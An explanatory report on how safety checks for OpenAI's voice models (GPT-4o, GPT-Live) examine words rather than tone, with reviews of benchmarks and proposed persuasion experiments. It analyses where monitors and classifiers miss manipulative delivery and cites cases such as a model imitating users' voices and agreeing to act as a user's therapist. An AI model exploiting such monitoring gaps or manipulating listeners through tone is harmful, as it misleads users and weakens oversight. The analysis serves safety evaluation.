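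## What safety checks on deployed voice systems examine

OpenAI checks the words its voice models speak and tries to stop them from using unapproved voices, but it has not described any safety check on their tone. It explains its checks in two system cards, which are reports a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests and safeguards. The 2024 card for GPT-4o is fairly clear about which checks examined words and which examined sound. The July 2026 card for GPT-Live describes more ways to respond to a dangerous conversation but often does not specify whether a check examined words or sound.

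| Check | GPT-4o (2024) | GPT-Live (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful content during a call | Words | Not stated |
| Unapproved voices | Sound | Method not stated |
| Music | Presumably sound | Not mentioned |
| Scoring of replies in safety tests | Words, with a few exceptions | Not stated |
| People trying to make the model misbehave | They heard it speak | They presumably heard it speak |
| Effect on listeners' opinions | Measured in an experiment | No experiment reported |

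Both cards cover only OpenAI's products. Google, Amazon, Meta, xAI, Anthropic, and companies that make avatars or robots may examine tone more closely or less closely than OpenAI does.

### GPT-4o's words

OpenAI checked GPT-4o's voice conversations by transcribing what the user and the model said, then running its existing moderation classifier, a program that flags harmful language, on both transcripts. If the classifier found something in certain high-severity categories, the system blocked the answer. Because the classifier processed only text, it could not distinguish a confident spoken answer about whether two medicines can be taken together from a hesitant one with the same words.

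OpenAI restricted erotic and violent speech because such material might be "more evocative or harmful" aloud than in writing. It enforced the restriction by running the same classifier on a transcript of the user's request. That would catch a request for a violent story, but not a model reading a harmless story in a menacing voice.

The tests before release also relied mainly on words. OpenAI already had many written test questions, so it converted them to speech, played them to GPT-4o and scored "only the textual content" of the replies, except where it had to judge the audio directly. GPT-4o avoided unsafe content in 95 percent of the written tests and 93 percent of the spoken ones. It avoided refusing harmless requests 81 percent of the time in writing and 82 percent in speech. These results are good evidence that training GPT-4o to refuse in writing also taught it to refuse aloud, but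 they don't measure how the refusals sounded. A warm, teasing refusal would have scored the same as a firm one.

OpenAI acknowledged two weaknesses in this method. Synthetic questions might not represent the intonation, emotion, background noise and cross-talk of real calls, which could change how GPT-4o behaves. The replies might also contain sounds that a transcript omits, such as sound effects or the wrong voice. OpenAI's examples of these sounds did not include an overconfident or seductive tone.

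OpenAI also tested whether GPT-4o treated some users differently because of how they sounded. The company used 27 voice samples from English speakers from many countries and three of its own synthetic voices, and found no difference in safety behaviour. The test could detect bias against a user's accent, but because GPT-4o always answered in the same voice, Shimmer, it could not show whether the same answer would persuade people more in another voice.

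### Listening for the wrong voice

OpenAI built a classifier to check GPT-4o's speech because the model had accidentally imitated users' voices. The classifier ran while GPT-4o was generating audio and blocked the output if the voice didn't match the preset one. OpenAI tested it on other system voices, clips in which GPT-4o had copied a voice from the prompt, and recordings of people.

In English, the classifier caught every meaningful deviation in the test (100 percent recall), and about 4 percent of its alarms were false (96 percent precision). In other languages, recall was also 100 percent and precision was 95 percent, though OpenAI warned that the system might disconnect more of these conversations than necessary.

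Precision depends on how common the problem is in the test, and OpenAI does not report that figure. If half the test clips contained the wrong voice, a precision of 96 percent would mean that the classifier wrongly flagged about 4.2 percent of the normal clips. At that rate, if only 100 of 100,000 real conversations contained the wrong voice, the classifier would catch all 100 but also interrupt about 4,200 normal conversations. The false alarm rate may have been much lower, because the test may have contained mostly normal clips. But false alarms are a difficulty for any monitor of a rare problem, including a monitor for manipulative tone.

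Tone would also be harder to classify than identity. A short stretch of speech is often enough to recognise whether the voice is the preset the user chose. The right tone depends on the subject and on how well supported the model's statements are, so a cheerful tone may suit a question about a birthday cake but not one about a biopsy.

An engineer could adapt the classifier to compare pitch, loudness and pace with the preset voice's usual range. This might catch an assistant that suddenly started whispering or shouting, but it would not catch one that always sounded too sure of itself, because that tone would be part of the usual range.

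### Checks during a GPT-Live call

During a conversation, OpenAI checks what the user says and what GPT-Live generates. If its system detects potentially unsafe content, it can interrupt the model, steer it towards a safer answer, play a spoken safety message or show support resources on the screen. In higher-risk cases, it can end the call.

Teenagers have additional protections. According to OpenAI's launch announcement, parents can decide whether their child may use ChatGPT Voice, and those with linked accounts may be notified if there are signs of possible self-harm.

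OpenAI does not specify whether the live checks analyse sound. It designed them to be on a par with the checks on its text models, and it reviews voice conversations and enforces its policies with the same systems it uses for text. Uberti and Malkani explained that parts of the safety infrastructure still rely on the conversation record, which the server divides into turns. This suggests that much of the checking is still based on words.

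OpenAI mentions new safeguards designed specifically for voice. Most of those it describes are new ways to respond, such as playing a spoken message, rather than new signals to detect. Its description would also fit a detector that noticed panic in a user's voice, but determining whether the assistant caused that panic is a separate task.

OpenAI still limits ChatGPT to predefined voices and has safeguards to stop GPT-Live from imitating a real person. It has not said whether these safeguards include the 2024 classifier. On 31 July it also began adding a watermark called SynthID to supported GPT-Live audio. A *watermark* is a hidden signal that software can use to identify where a recording came from. It could help someone check the source of a suspicious voice message, but it would not show whether the message was manipulative.

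OpenAI measures how GPT-Live times its speech to assess how well the model converses. When it announced GPT-Live-1 for developers, OpenAI reported that the model scored 30 percentage points higher than an earlier model, GPT-Realtime-2.1, on a benchmark of pauses, turn-taking, interruptions and backchannels. Such a benchmark will reward a well-timed "mhmm" even if the user has just said that antibiotics kill the flu virus. The measuring tools largely exist, and a safety test could use them to check whether the model gives such signals after false claims.

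### What "voice-native" tests grade

The GPT-Live card reports two sets of tests that OpenAI calls "voice-native". The first used recordings of conversations that users had agreed to share to help improve OpenAI's models. For the second, OpenAI generated written prompts from its safety policies, some covering situations that rarely come up in real conversations, and converted them into speech.

The real recordings improve on the 2024 method because they can contain the hesitation, background noise and emotion that synthetic questions may lack. But it isn't clear that GPT-Live received them as audio. OpenAI says it would "transcribe the audio, generate the model's response, and evaluate that response" for safety. GPT-Live may have received only the transcript, in which case the test would lose what made the recordings more realistic. Or it may have received the recording, and a grader used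 the transcript to understand the question.

OpenAI states more clearly that it used the synthetic prompts as audio inputs, but it doesn't say for either test whether the grader heard the reply or read it. The term "voice-native" doesn't settle this, because OpenAI introduces the tests as focusing on the distinctive ways people use voice models, which describes the questions and not the grading.

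OpenAI seems more likely to have graded the text of the replies than the audio. It graded most replies that way in 2024, and GPT-Live produces text along with its speech, so a grader can read the reply without another transcription step. But the card doesn't rule out the use of a model that listens to the audio.

### The emotional-reliance scores

The table compares GPT-Live-1 with Advanced Voice Mode in the six categories that both tests covered. Higher scores are better.

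| | Real recordings: Advanced Voice Mode | Real recordings: GPT-Live-1 | Synthetic prompts: Advanced Voice Mode | Synthetic prompts: GPT-Live-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Personal data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
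| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |

GPT-Live-1's score for emotional reliance improved a great deal on synthetic prompts but fell from 0.88 to 0.82 on real recordings, where it was the model's lowest score. The smaller GPT-Live-1 mini improved from 0.72 to 0.89 on synthetic prompts but stayed at 0.78 on real recordings.

OpenAI notes that the drop for GPT-Live-1 is not statistically significant. It does not give the number of prompts, but the scores allow a rough estimate. If each score is the share of *n* prompts that a model handled safely, and the two sets of answers are independent, the test statistic is:

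*z* = (0.88 − 0.82) / √(2 × 0.85 × 0.15 / *n*)

Here 0.85 is the average of the two scores. The difference becomes significant at about 270 prompts, where *z* reaches 1.96. The test probably used fewer, since both models presumably answered the same prompts and a paired comparison usually needs a smaller sample.

A test of that size can't show whether GPT-Live is worse than its predecessor. If the figures are right, the share of failures rose from 12 to 18 percent. That difference could be due to chance, but a real increase that large would matter in a product with many millions of users.

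GPT-Live-1's lower score on emotional reliance is a little harder to dismiss because of how the prompts were chosen. In the test that used real recordings, OpenAI built each category around cases where Advanced Voice Mode was not yet giving ideal responses. Choosing prompts that one model handles poorly tends to favour the other, so GPT-Live-1 scored lower despite this advantage. For the same reason, its large improvements in other categories probably overstate how much better it is in general.

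Neither set of scores estimates how often GPT-Live fails in ordinary use, because OpenAI deliberately made the tests difficult. OpenAI thinks the two sets differ because real conversations are more ambiguous, often have longer histories and include users who persistently try to steer the model. It also says that failures on real recordings can be subtler and less severe. That seems plausible for emotional reliance. A policy-based prompt might have a user say that she no longer needs her friends, whereas a real user may mention, for the fourth evening in a row, that she has cancelled plans with them.

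In an October 2025 addendum to the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI said its emotional-reliance test for text models checks for content that violates its policies on unhealthy dependence or attachment to ChatGPT. Language models did the grading. If the GPT-Live test works the same way, its score measures whether replies break those policies, not whether users become dependent.

Suppose a lonely man tells GPT-Live that it understands him better than anyone does. It answers, "I'm glad it helps to talk. Is there a friend you could call tonight?" A grader who read the transcript would probably approve, because the reply encourages him to contact other people. But if GPT-Live sounded eager when it said it was glad and bored when it mentioned the friend, he might feel encouraged to keep talking to it instead, and the grader couldn't tell that from the transcript.

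The mental-health score may have a similar limitation. OpenAI's addendum for GPT-5.1 describes tests of how its text models respond when users show signs of problems such as isolated delusions or psychosis. Some signs of such problems can be heard in a person's voice, such as unusually fast speech. If GPT-Live worked from transcripts in the test on real recordings, it could not have detected these vocal signs.

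OpenAI's planned monitoring after launch could reveal patterns that tests of single replies can't, such as people spending more time talking to ChatGPT each week. But usage records alone wouldn't show whether the cause was the voice, the words or an event in the person's life, such as a recent divorce.

### Manipulation and persuasion

In *red teaming*, people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. It is the part of the safety process where someone is most likely to notice a strange tone. For GPT-4o, OpenAI recruited more than 100 external testers who spoke 45 languages in total. In the last phase, they talked to the model in real time through the iPhone app. They found anecdotal evidence that background noise, echoes and interruptions could weaken its safeguards.

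OpenAI used internal and external testers for GPT-Live. They tested an early version before any safety training, then did two more rounds as OpenAI improved the safeguards. They tested without the live checks, which could have hidden weaknesses in the model itself. The topics included emotional reliance, self-harm, voices that sound like a child's, changes to the audio, and "scams and manipulation".

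OpenAI doesn't explain what the testers did under that last heading. They may have tested whether GPT-Live would help them deceive someone else, or whether it manipulated the person talking to it. These problems need different tests, because a fraudster's request is usually clear from the words, while pressure on a user may come from an urgent tone or a badly timed interruption.

Even an attentive tester can't measure the effect of a model's delivery by talking to it. She might notice that GPT-Live sounds pushy, but a pleasant voice that persuades five more people in a hundred would not seem unusual in any one conversation. She also knows she is testing a model, so she may react differently from a customer choosing an energy supplier.

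The GPT-Live card reports no persuasion experiment. In 2024, persuasion was one of four categories in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its procedure for assessing severe risks. OpenAI tested GPT-4o's voice on thousands of people and rated the risk as low. Under the rules then, a high score in any category would have delayed release until OpenAI reduced the risk. The GPT-Live card lists only three tracked categories: biological and chemical risk, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement.

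OpenAI may have tested GPT-Live's persuasiveness without publishing the results, and it may have good reasons to keep quiet about a safeguard that people could learn to evade. The card states that OpenAI skipped its self-improvement tests because GPT-Live is less capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking, a text model, on several evaluations of intelligence. For persuasion, the card gives neither a result nor a reason for leaving one out, so the evidence doesn't show whether OpenAI tested it.

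The reason OpenAI gives for skipping the self-improvement tests would not justify skipping persuasion tests as well. If a text model is better at research than GPT-Live, the text model's results may set a reasonable upper limit on what GPT-Live can do alone. But a text model has no voice, so its results can't show how much GPT-Live's voice adds to its persuasiveness.

OpenAI has not disclosed a monitor for tone, which is weaker evidence that none exists than an explicit statement would be. Still, people outside the company can't rely on a check they don't know about or judge how well it works. OpenAI could remove most of the doubt by stating whether its graders hear the replies and whether any live classifier receives audio.

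### Products that other companies build

The July tests covered GPT-Live as ChatGPT users received it, including its ability to pass hard questions to another OpenAI model. OpenAI's developer customers can now change several parts of that system. They can give instructions about tone, choose a text model from OpenAI or another company to work in the background, and apply for a custom voice.

The July results may therefore not apply when a company combines GPT-Live with another developer's text model and tells it to sound urgent. OpenAI's live checks may still catch dangerous content, but the company would need to test the combination to know how it affects customers.

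The voice model has also changed. 凤凰网 reports that GPT-Live-1.1 has powered the voice feature for ChatGPT Plus and Pro subscribers since 15 October and follows instructions better than before. If that includes instructions about tone, a developer who asks for an urgent voice is now more likely to get one. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a separate system card for GPT-Live-1.1, so the July scores shouldn't be applied to the newer model.

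A robot would add more behavior that OpenAI could not check. If a manufacturer connected GPT-Live to a robot's loudspeaker, the words and voice would pass through OpenAI's system, but the manufacturer's software would presumably control how close the robot stood to people. OpenAI could end the conversation, but it might not know that the robot was blocking someone's way out.

### Checking speech before the user hears it

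A reviewer of written chats can hold back a message until a safety check finishes. Holding back speech delays the assistant's reply, and an extra half-second can be enough to make it sound reluctant, so the check would change the delivery it was supposed to examine.

The alternative is to let GPT-Live speak while the check runs. At 180 words per minute, "It is safe to take these together" takes a little over two seconds to say, so a check that needs one second to react may not stop a false answer until the listener has heard most of it. A check on the words can act sooner if the system generates the text before the sound.

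Checking tone takes longer because prosody develops over a whole sentence. The confident and hesitant answers about the medicines differ partly in the pitch of the last word. A check can't detect that difference until the model has generated the word, and by then the user has usually heard the rest of the sentence.

A model that generates speech faster than it is played could give the checker time to examine the audio before the user hears it. This works well for a recorded bedtime story, but less well for a full-duplex conversation, where the user may interrupt at any moment and make the prepared audio useless. Backchannels are even harder to delay, because an "mhmm" that arrives a second late may seem to endorse the next thing the user says.

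Stopping a reply halfway can cause problems. If GPT-Live says "You should stop taking" and then falls silent, the user may draw a dangerous conclusion. OpenAI can also steer the model towards a safer answer, which may work better here because the model can correct what it has said. An assistant that had sounded too sure could add, "I'm not certain about that, so please ask a pharmacist."

### Keeping recordings for later

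Reviewers could avoid the time pressure by listening to calls afterwards, but someone would have to store the audio. A recording can reveal more about the user than a transcript, including her approximate age, her accent and whether she is crying. It may also contain the voices of children or visitors who never agreed to talk to an AI.

OpenAI says its test on real conversations uses only recordings from people who have chosen to share them. It also says it checks whether they have since deleted the data or opted out, and takes steps to remove personal information, but it doesn't explain how it de-identifies the audio. Removing a name from a recording is fairly easy, but the voice itself can identify someone. Software could disguise the voice by changing its pitch and timbre, though this might also remove a tremble that would let a reviewer recognize that the user was frightened.

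Asking for permission is right, but it affects which conversations reviewers can study. Someone who tells ChatGPT every night that she can't cope without it may be less willing to share the recordings than someone who uses it to practise Spanish. The test of emotional reliance could therefore miss some of the most reliant users.

Getting permission to keep voice recordings is more complicated on the telephone. Yelp Host, a service from the business-review company Yelp, uses GPT-Live to answer calls about restaurant reservations and food orders. Someone who calls to book a table may not have seen any ChatGPT settings, so the business would need another way to ask whether it may keep a recording of her voice.

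To reduce the privacy risks of recording calls, a company could keep the assistant's audio and only a transcript of the user's words. The assistant speaks in a preset voice, so its audio does not contain the user's voice unless the recording picks up an echo. A reviewer could still hear whether the assistant sounded urgent when it recommended a product, and could read what the user had asked. The words might still be private, since an answer about an HIV test can reveal as much as the question. The company would also need to keep the transcript and audio aligned in time to show where the assistant interrupted. It could keep even less by storing only the assistant's pitch, loudness and pauses alongside the transcript, but its reviewers would then have to decide in advance which features of the voice mattered.

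## How delivery can be tested

Tests of delivery can show whether a model responds properly to the user's tone of voice, whether an automated judge can detect harm in a recording, and whether the model's own delivery changes what people believe or do. Most benchmarks measure how models and judges respond to sound. Researchers have to run experiments with people to find out whether a voice influences them.

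### Whether models respond to the user's tone

*VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests eight speech models and model variants on 22 tasks in English and Chinese. Some tasks use harmful words, while in others the words are harmless and the risk comes from the sound, as when a child's voice asks how to use a power drill or someone who wants to drive is slurring their speech.

To check that a capable model would know what to do, the researchers also gave three text models the same requests with the missing information written out, as in "The speaker is a child". The table shows how often the best speech model and the best text model mentioned the risk and either warned the user or refused.

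| What the sound reveals | Best speech model | Best text model, told in words |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker is a child | 49.3% | 92.5% |
| The speaker is angry and asking about a dangerous tool | 20.0% | 88.8% |
| The speaker is slurring | 76.1% | 100% |
| A child is listening in the background | 49.3% | 99.5% |

GPT-4o-Audio answered every request spoken in a child's voice as if an adult had asked. The scoring was strict, since a cautious answer earned no credit unless it mentioned that the speaker was a child or was angry. But every speech model got a reminder that the sound of a request might matter, so the models might do worse in ordinary use.

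*Hear2Act* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) tested whether tone affects a model's decisions over a whole conversation. In each of 480 scenarios, a simulated user wants something such as a cheap flight and has three needs she hasn't mentioned. The assistant has to find the best of 11 options by asking questions and making recommendations. If an option is nearly right, she may just say "That could work..." in a hesitant voice.

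Two small open models found the best option 14.3 percent of the time from a transcript and 15.1 percent when they also received the audio. That rose to 39.6 percent when they first had to write down whether the user seemed satisfied and then used that note with the transcript. With the correct answer about the user's satisfaction instead of their own note, they reached 40.5 percent. The models could evidently extract the information from the user's voice, but they hardly used it until they had written it down.

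Some of that improvement may have had little to do with tone. In a related test, text models found the best option 34.8 percent of the time without notes and 68.1 percent of the time with correct notes. Notes that always described the user as unsatisfied raised the figure to 53.3 percent, presumably because they discouraged the models from stopping too early.

Commercial systems also tend to act on what a speaker says rather than how they sound. In *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen*, Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou (2026) had four systems from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba handle simulated phone calls. In one call, a woman tells an emergency dispatcher that nothing is wrong while she is crying. In another, a customer authorises a transfer of $8,400 in a frightened voice. The systems ended all 20 calls with the crying woman and approved 19 of the 20 transfers.

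Three of the four systems could reliably detect the distress or fear when the researchers asked directly. When told not to rely on the words alone, the systems escalated 15 of the 20 transfers involving a frightened caller, but they still hung up on the crying caller 19 times out of 20. The results are too uniform to be chance, though they come from only three scripted situations with synthetic callers.

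When a user's tone has no effect on a model, the model may have failed to detect it. In *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It*, Luo, Lu and Salam (2026) recorded 353 questions with neutral or frustrated wording, each in a neutral and a frustrated voice. The frustrated voice had no detectable effect on the accuracy of seven of the eight models. This may not be a strength, because when the wording was neutral, no model labelled more than 3.1 percent of the frustrated voices as frustrated. People listening to short excerpts told the two voices apart 65.3 percent of the time. A future model that detects frustration better might also be more affected by it.

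The user's tone of voice already affects some models. *RoleBreak* (2026) reports that a role-playing model's safety score varied by 4.5 points depending on whether the same user lines sounded neutral, happy, angry or sad. The score for the emotional quality of the model's own speech varied by only half a point.

A model that detects tone well could use that ability for or against the user. If a customer hesitates, an assistant could ask what is bothering her, or it could use the hesitation as a cue to press harder. Hear2Act rewards only the helpful use, because the assistant succeeds by finding the option that suits her. A test in which the assistant earned a commission might reward pressing harder.

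### Whether automated judges can detect harm

In *LALM-as-a-Judge*, Ivry and Watanabe (2026) built a test for automated judges that listen to conversations. They took 100 harmless spoken dialogues and had GPT-4o rewrite one turn at a time to make it harmful. The new turns covered eight categories, such as harassment and deception, at five levels of severity, and a text-to-speech system spoke them. Rewriting about 600 turns this way produced 24,000 harmful versions.

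The researchers tested six audio-language models and Llama, a text-only model, as judges that rated the safety of a dialogue from 0 to 1. A good judge's rating should fall clearly even for the kind of harm it finds hardest to detect, so the researchers averaged the fall at each level of severity and reported the smallest average. In the main comparison, which included three of the audio models, Llama scored 0.457 with perfect transcripts, while the best audio model scored 0.280 with both the recording and the transcript.

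Llama did much worse with transcripts from a speech recogniser. Its figure dropped to 0.282, although the recogniser got fewer than 2 percent of the words in the harmful turns wrong. A few errors can matter a lot if they remove the words that make a sentence harmful.

Sound helped judges with some categories, including deception. They put two levels of deception in the right order of severity about 61 percent of the time with a transcript alone and about 76 percent when they also had the audio. Ivry and Watanabe also played the judges recordings with very short segments reversed, which makes the words unintelligible but keeps much of the rhythm and loudness. Delivery still affected some judges' ratings, but did not always make them more accurate.

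The benchmark mainly tests whether judges can detect harmful words in speech, not a harmful delivery, because GPT-4o put the harm in the words.

Manipulation is harder to recognise than open abuse. *Detecting Mental Manipulation in Speech via Synthetic Multi-Speaker Dialogue* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested the open model Qwen2.5-Omni on film dialogues converted to synthetic speech. Earlier annotators had labelled each dialogue as manipulative or not from its script. The model detected 87 of 250 manipulative dialogues (34.8 percent) and wrongly flagged 16 of the 90 non-manipulative ones. Published results for written scripts are better, but they come from different models, so the gap isn't due only to the difference between speech and text.

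People also found the task hard. Volunteers judged 100 of the dialogues, half of them labelled manipulative. Their majority verdicts matched the labels 72 percent of the time when they read the script and 56 percent when they listened. With only 100 dialogues, 56 percent is not clearly better than the 50 percent expected from guessing. But the labels came from people who had read the scripts, so the listeners may have been right to disagree if a synthetic voice made a threat sound like a joke. Chen and colleagues also caution that being harder to detect in speech doesn't necessarily make manipulation more effective, since a badly acted threat may not work on anyone.

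*Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?* (Miller, Chandra and Saligrama, 2026), an audit published in August, shows more precisely where automated judges go wrong. It used synthetic recordings of 189 user remarks, each spoken in two emotional tones, with a reply to suit each tone. In one version of the test, the judge heard a single recording and chose the better reply. In the other, it heard both recordings and matched each to its reply. Guessing would give 50 percent in both versions. The table shows results for judges told to attend to emotion and prosody.

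| Judge | Single recording | Pair of recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 65.3% | 91.0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 60.1% | 86.0% |
| GPT-4o | 53.8% | 55.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-Omni | 47.1% | 54.1% |

The large gap between singles and pairs appears mainly in Google's Gemini models, since nearly all the other judges scored close to chance in both versions. Gemini-3-Pro could often both name the emotion in a recording and choose the right reply when told the emotion. In 26 percent of those cases, it still chose the wrong reply from the recording alone. Five people who tried the single-recording version scored between 62 and 100 percent, so some items may have been ambiguous.

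Before release, a developer can generate the same sentence in two deliveries and ask a judge to compare them. A monitor on a live call has only one delivery, so the developer could have the system's default voice read the same words and give the monitor both recordings. Miller and colleagues did not test this approach. Their study tested whether a reply suits the user's tone, which is a different task from deciding whether the assistant's own tone is harmful.

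Models also make errors when they compare two recordings. For *ParaPairAudioBench*, Jeon, Jwa and colleagues (2026) gave five models 5,175 pairs of recordings and asked which recording in each pair better fitted a description, such as a whisper or stress on a certain word. The models were on average 32 percentage points less accurate than people, and they rarely recognised a tie. GPT-4o Audio picked the right recording 69.0 percent of the time when one fitted the requested style better, but it recognised only 3.8 percent of the ties. Another model's accuracy changed by 29.4 points depending on which recording came first. If a developer used such a model to compare two equally harmless voices, the model would probably pick one as worse.

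Automated judges seem more dependable when they rank whole systems, since errors on individual recordings can cancel out. In *SpeechParaling-Bench* (2026), automated rankings of speech models correlated with human rankings at 0.90 in Chinese and 1.00 in English. A developer could use such a ranking to choose between two models, but not to find the call in which an assistant pressured a frightened customer.

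Human raters are also an imperfect standard. *Benchmarking Speech-to-Speech Translation Models* (2026) found that raters agreed least about rhythm, expression and intonation, except in clean recordings such as podcasts.

### Measuring the assistant's own voice

*Probing Warmth-Mediated Harm in Speech-Enabled LLMs for Mental-Health Conversations* (Kim, Jagdagdorj and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) measured how an assistant's voice changed during a conversation. The researchers wrote 38 scripts in which a user gradually confides in OpenAI's gpt-realtime, then asks it to check in on her every day or to be her therapist. The model agreed in 58 percent of the spoken conversations and 63 percent of the written ones, a difference of two conversations. Its voice was faster, lower and quieter in the final reply than in the first three.

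Kim and colleagues interpret this as a move away from warmth, but some people might find a lower, quieter voice more intimate. The final reply also used different words from the earlier ones, so the change in voice may partly reflect what the model was saying. Researchers can avoid that problem with a fixed script. In *Do AI Voices Learn Social Nuances?* (2025), 22 voices from Google and OpenAI read the same 105-word passage ten times in a casual style and ten times in a polite one.

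The table shows which question each of the main tests helps to answer.

| Test | What the researchers scored | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, VoxSafeBench | Whether replies took account of risks in the sound | Does the model respond to the user's voice? |
| Liu and colleagues, Hear2Act | Whether the assistant found the option that suited the user | Does the model respond to the user's voice? |
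| Bartelds and colleagues | What the system did at the end of the call | Does the model respond to the user's voice? |
| Ivry and Watanabe, LALM-as-a-Judge | Safety ratings of dialogues | Can a judge detect harm, mostly in the words? |
| Chen and colleagues, film dialogues | Verdicts on whether a dialogue was manipulative | Can a judge detect harm? |
| Miller and colleagues | Choice of the reply that suits a tone | Can a judge make use of tone? |
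| Kim and colleagues | Pitch, pace and loudness of the assistant | How does the assistant's delivery change? |

An assistant could do well on every test in the table and still have a voice that persuades people to take the wrong medicine, because none of these tests measured a listener's beliefs or choices.

### An experiment on the delivery effect

For a given sentence, the delivery effect is:

E[*Y* | words *w*, delivery *d*₁] − E[*Y* | words *w*, delivery *d*₀]

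*Y* is the outcome the researchers measure, such as how sure a listener is, from 0 to 100, that two medicines are safe together. E stands for the average outcome among people who hear those words in that delivery. If the average is 71 after a confident "It is safe to take these together" and 69 after a hesitant one, the delivery effect is 2 points. The researchers should assign listeners to the two versions at random, so that the groups differ only by chance before they listen.

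Both versions must contain exactly the same words, preferably ones the system has actually said. Zhang and colleagues came close to this in their Mandarin experiment but adjusted some texts to suit the voices.

The researchers then vary one acoustic feature, such as the pitch of the last word. Asking a speech model for a "confident" voice is easier but can change several features at once. When Luo and colleagues asked for a frustrated voice, the neutrally worded recordings also became shorter for 234 of the 353 questions. Software that edits an existing recording gives more control.

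Researchers can study several features at once by combining them. *What Makes Synthetic Speech Sound Sarcastic?* (2026) describes an experiment with two levels each of pitch variation, loudness and duration, which gave eight versions of each of 24 sentences. Each participant heard every combination of features three times but every sentence only once. Hearing two versions of the same sentence might have revealed what the experiment was about.

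Before measuring influence, the researchers should check that people can hear the difference between the confident and hesitant versions. Luo and colleagues requested a "strongly frustrated" voice, but their listeners found the frustration subtle. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A barrier or a booster?*, found that people recognised emotions in Mandarin less accurately when the voice was synthetic. If the two versions sound the same to everyone, finding no effect shows only that the recordings were unsuitable. A separate group of listeners can do this check, so that the main participants don't pay special attention to the voice.

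The main experiment should measure both belief and choice, since people can comply without being convinced. Choices are more informative when they have consequences, so participants could earn a bonus for deciding correctly whether to follow the assistant's advice.

A test of delivery should include some bad advice as well as good. If a confident voice makes people follow both more often by the same amount, it has made them more compliant without helping them tell the two apart.

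### How many people an experiment needs

Small effects require large experiments. Suppose researchers want to detect a difference of 2 points on a 100-point scale, and individual answers have a standard deviation of 25 points. They use the usual 5 percent two-sided test and want an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect if it is real. The number of people needed in each group is:

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 25² / 2² = 2,450

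Here 1.96 comes from the 5 percent significance level and 0.84 from the 80 percent chance of detection. Two groups therefore need about 4,900 people. This number is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so detecting a 1-point difference would take four times as many people and detecting a 4-point difference would take a quarter as many.

An average rise of 2 points can matter because it may come from large changes in a few people. If a confident voice raised belief by 50 points in 4 percent of listeners and had no effect on the rest, the average would rise by 2 points. In a medical product, those few listeners could be the ones who take a dangerous combination of tablets.

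A large sample can also rule out an effect. If the groups showed no difference, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about −1.4 to 1.4 points with 2,450 people per group, and from about −4.9 to 4.9 points with 200 per group. A company that tested 400 people and reported "no significant effect" could therefore have missed an effect more than twice the size of the one in this example.

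Researchers can recruit fewer people if they ask participants for their opinion beforehand and adjust for it. If the first answers correlate at 0.7 with the later ones, the adjustment cuts the required sample by about half, to roughly 1,250 per group. However, people may stick to an answer they have already given.

Testing more people on one sentence gives a precise result for that sentence only. A developer who wants to know how a voice affects people in general needs to test many sentences on different subjects, and preferably several voices, because two sentences or two speakers can differ in ways unrelated to the feature being tested.

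### Combinations, baselines and live conversations

The effect of one cue often depends on another cue or on the words. For instance, falling intonation tended to help strong arguments and hurt weak ones in Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues' experiments. Researchers would need about 4,900 people in each of four groups, or 19,600 in total, to detect a 2-point difference between two delivery effects, such as those for strong and weak arguments. Testing every combination of features soon becomes impractical, since five features with three levels each give 243 voices.

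Results from one culture may not hold in another. Danish speakers, for example, answer questions more slowly on average than Japanese speakers, so a pause that sounds normal to a Danish listener may sound reluctant to a Japanese one. Preparing test materials can also leave some speakers out. Wang and colleagues discarded recordings that a speech recogniser transcribed badly, which removed 9.2 percent of clips in African-accented English but no more than 5.3 percent in any variety of Chinese.

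Choosing *d*₀ is a more basic difficulty, because no delivery is neutral. A flat voice may sound bored or cold, and even a silent pause can suggest doubt. Suppose average belief is 71 after a confident voice, 69 after a flat one and 64 after a hesitant one. The effect of the confident voice is then 2 points compared with the flat voice, or 7 compared with the hesitant one. A company could make its product look harmless by comparing it with another persuasive voice.

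Researchers can partly deal with this by naming the two deliveries they compare and reporting every comparison. When a company replaces its assistant's voice, the natural baseline is the old voice, because comparing the two measures the effect of the change.

Researchers can judge a delivery against the assistant's accuracy, without needing a neutral voice for comparison. If an assistant is right about 80 percent of the time on one kind of question, listeners should on average be about 80 percent sure of its answers. Researchers could test several deliveries to see which brings listeners closest to that figure and which best helps them tell right answers from wrong ones. This method works for questions about medicines or train times, but not for questions such as whether to support a tax or how much to confide in a chatbot.

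Recordings also can't show what happens when a system adapts to the person it is talking to. If a customer sounds doubtful, the assistant may change both its tone and its argument, so the words are no longer fixed. Researchers could save the assistant's replies and play them to new listeners in different deliveries. That isolates the effect of delivery, but the new listeners hear a tone the system adapted to someone else.

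Another test is to randomly assign people to different versions of a live system, as in the trial reported in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*. This measures the combined effect of words and delivery, which a company needs to know before releasing one of the versions.

Researchers could study adaptation more directly by borrowing from the experiment on avatars that copied head movements. Half the users would hear the tone that the system chose for them, and the other half would hear the tone it chose for a different user at the same point in a similar conversation. Both groups would hear natural variation in tone, but it would respond to the user only in the first group. A cascaded system would suit this best, because researchers could change how it reads a reply aloud without changing the text.

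### Testing gesture and distance

Researchers can test robots and avatars the same way, by fixing the voice as well as the words and varying one movement. The experiments with the storytelling Nao robot and the wheeled table already used a similar method.

To test the effect of distance, researchers could have a robot ask people for a donation from either 60 or 120 centimetres away. Some people will step back, so the researchers should record where the robot stopped and where each person ended up. They should compare donations by the robot's assigned distance, because people who dislike the robot may both step back and refuse to donate. Grouping people by their final position could therefore make closeness look more persuasive than it is.

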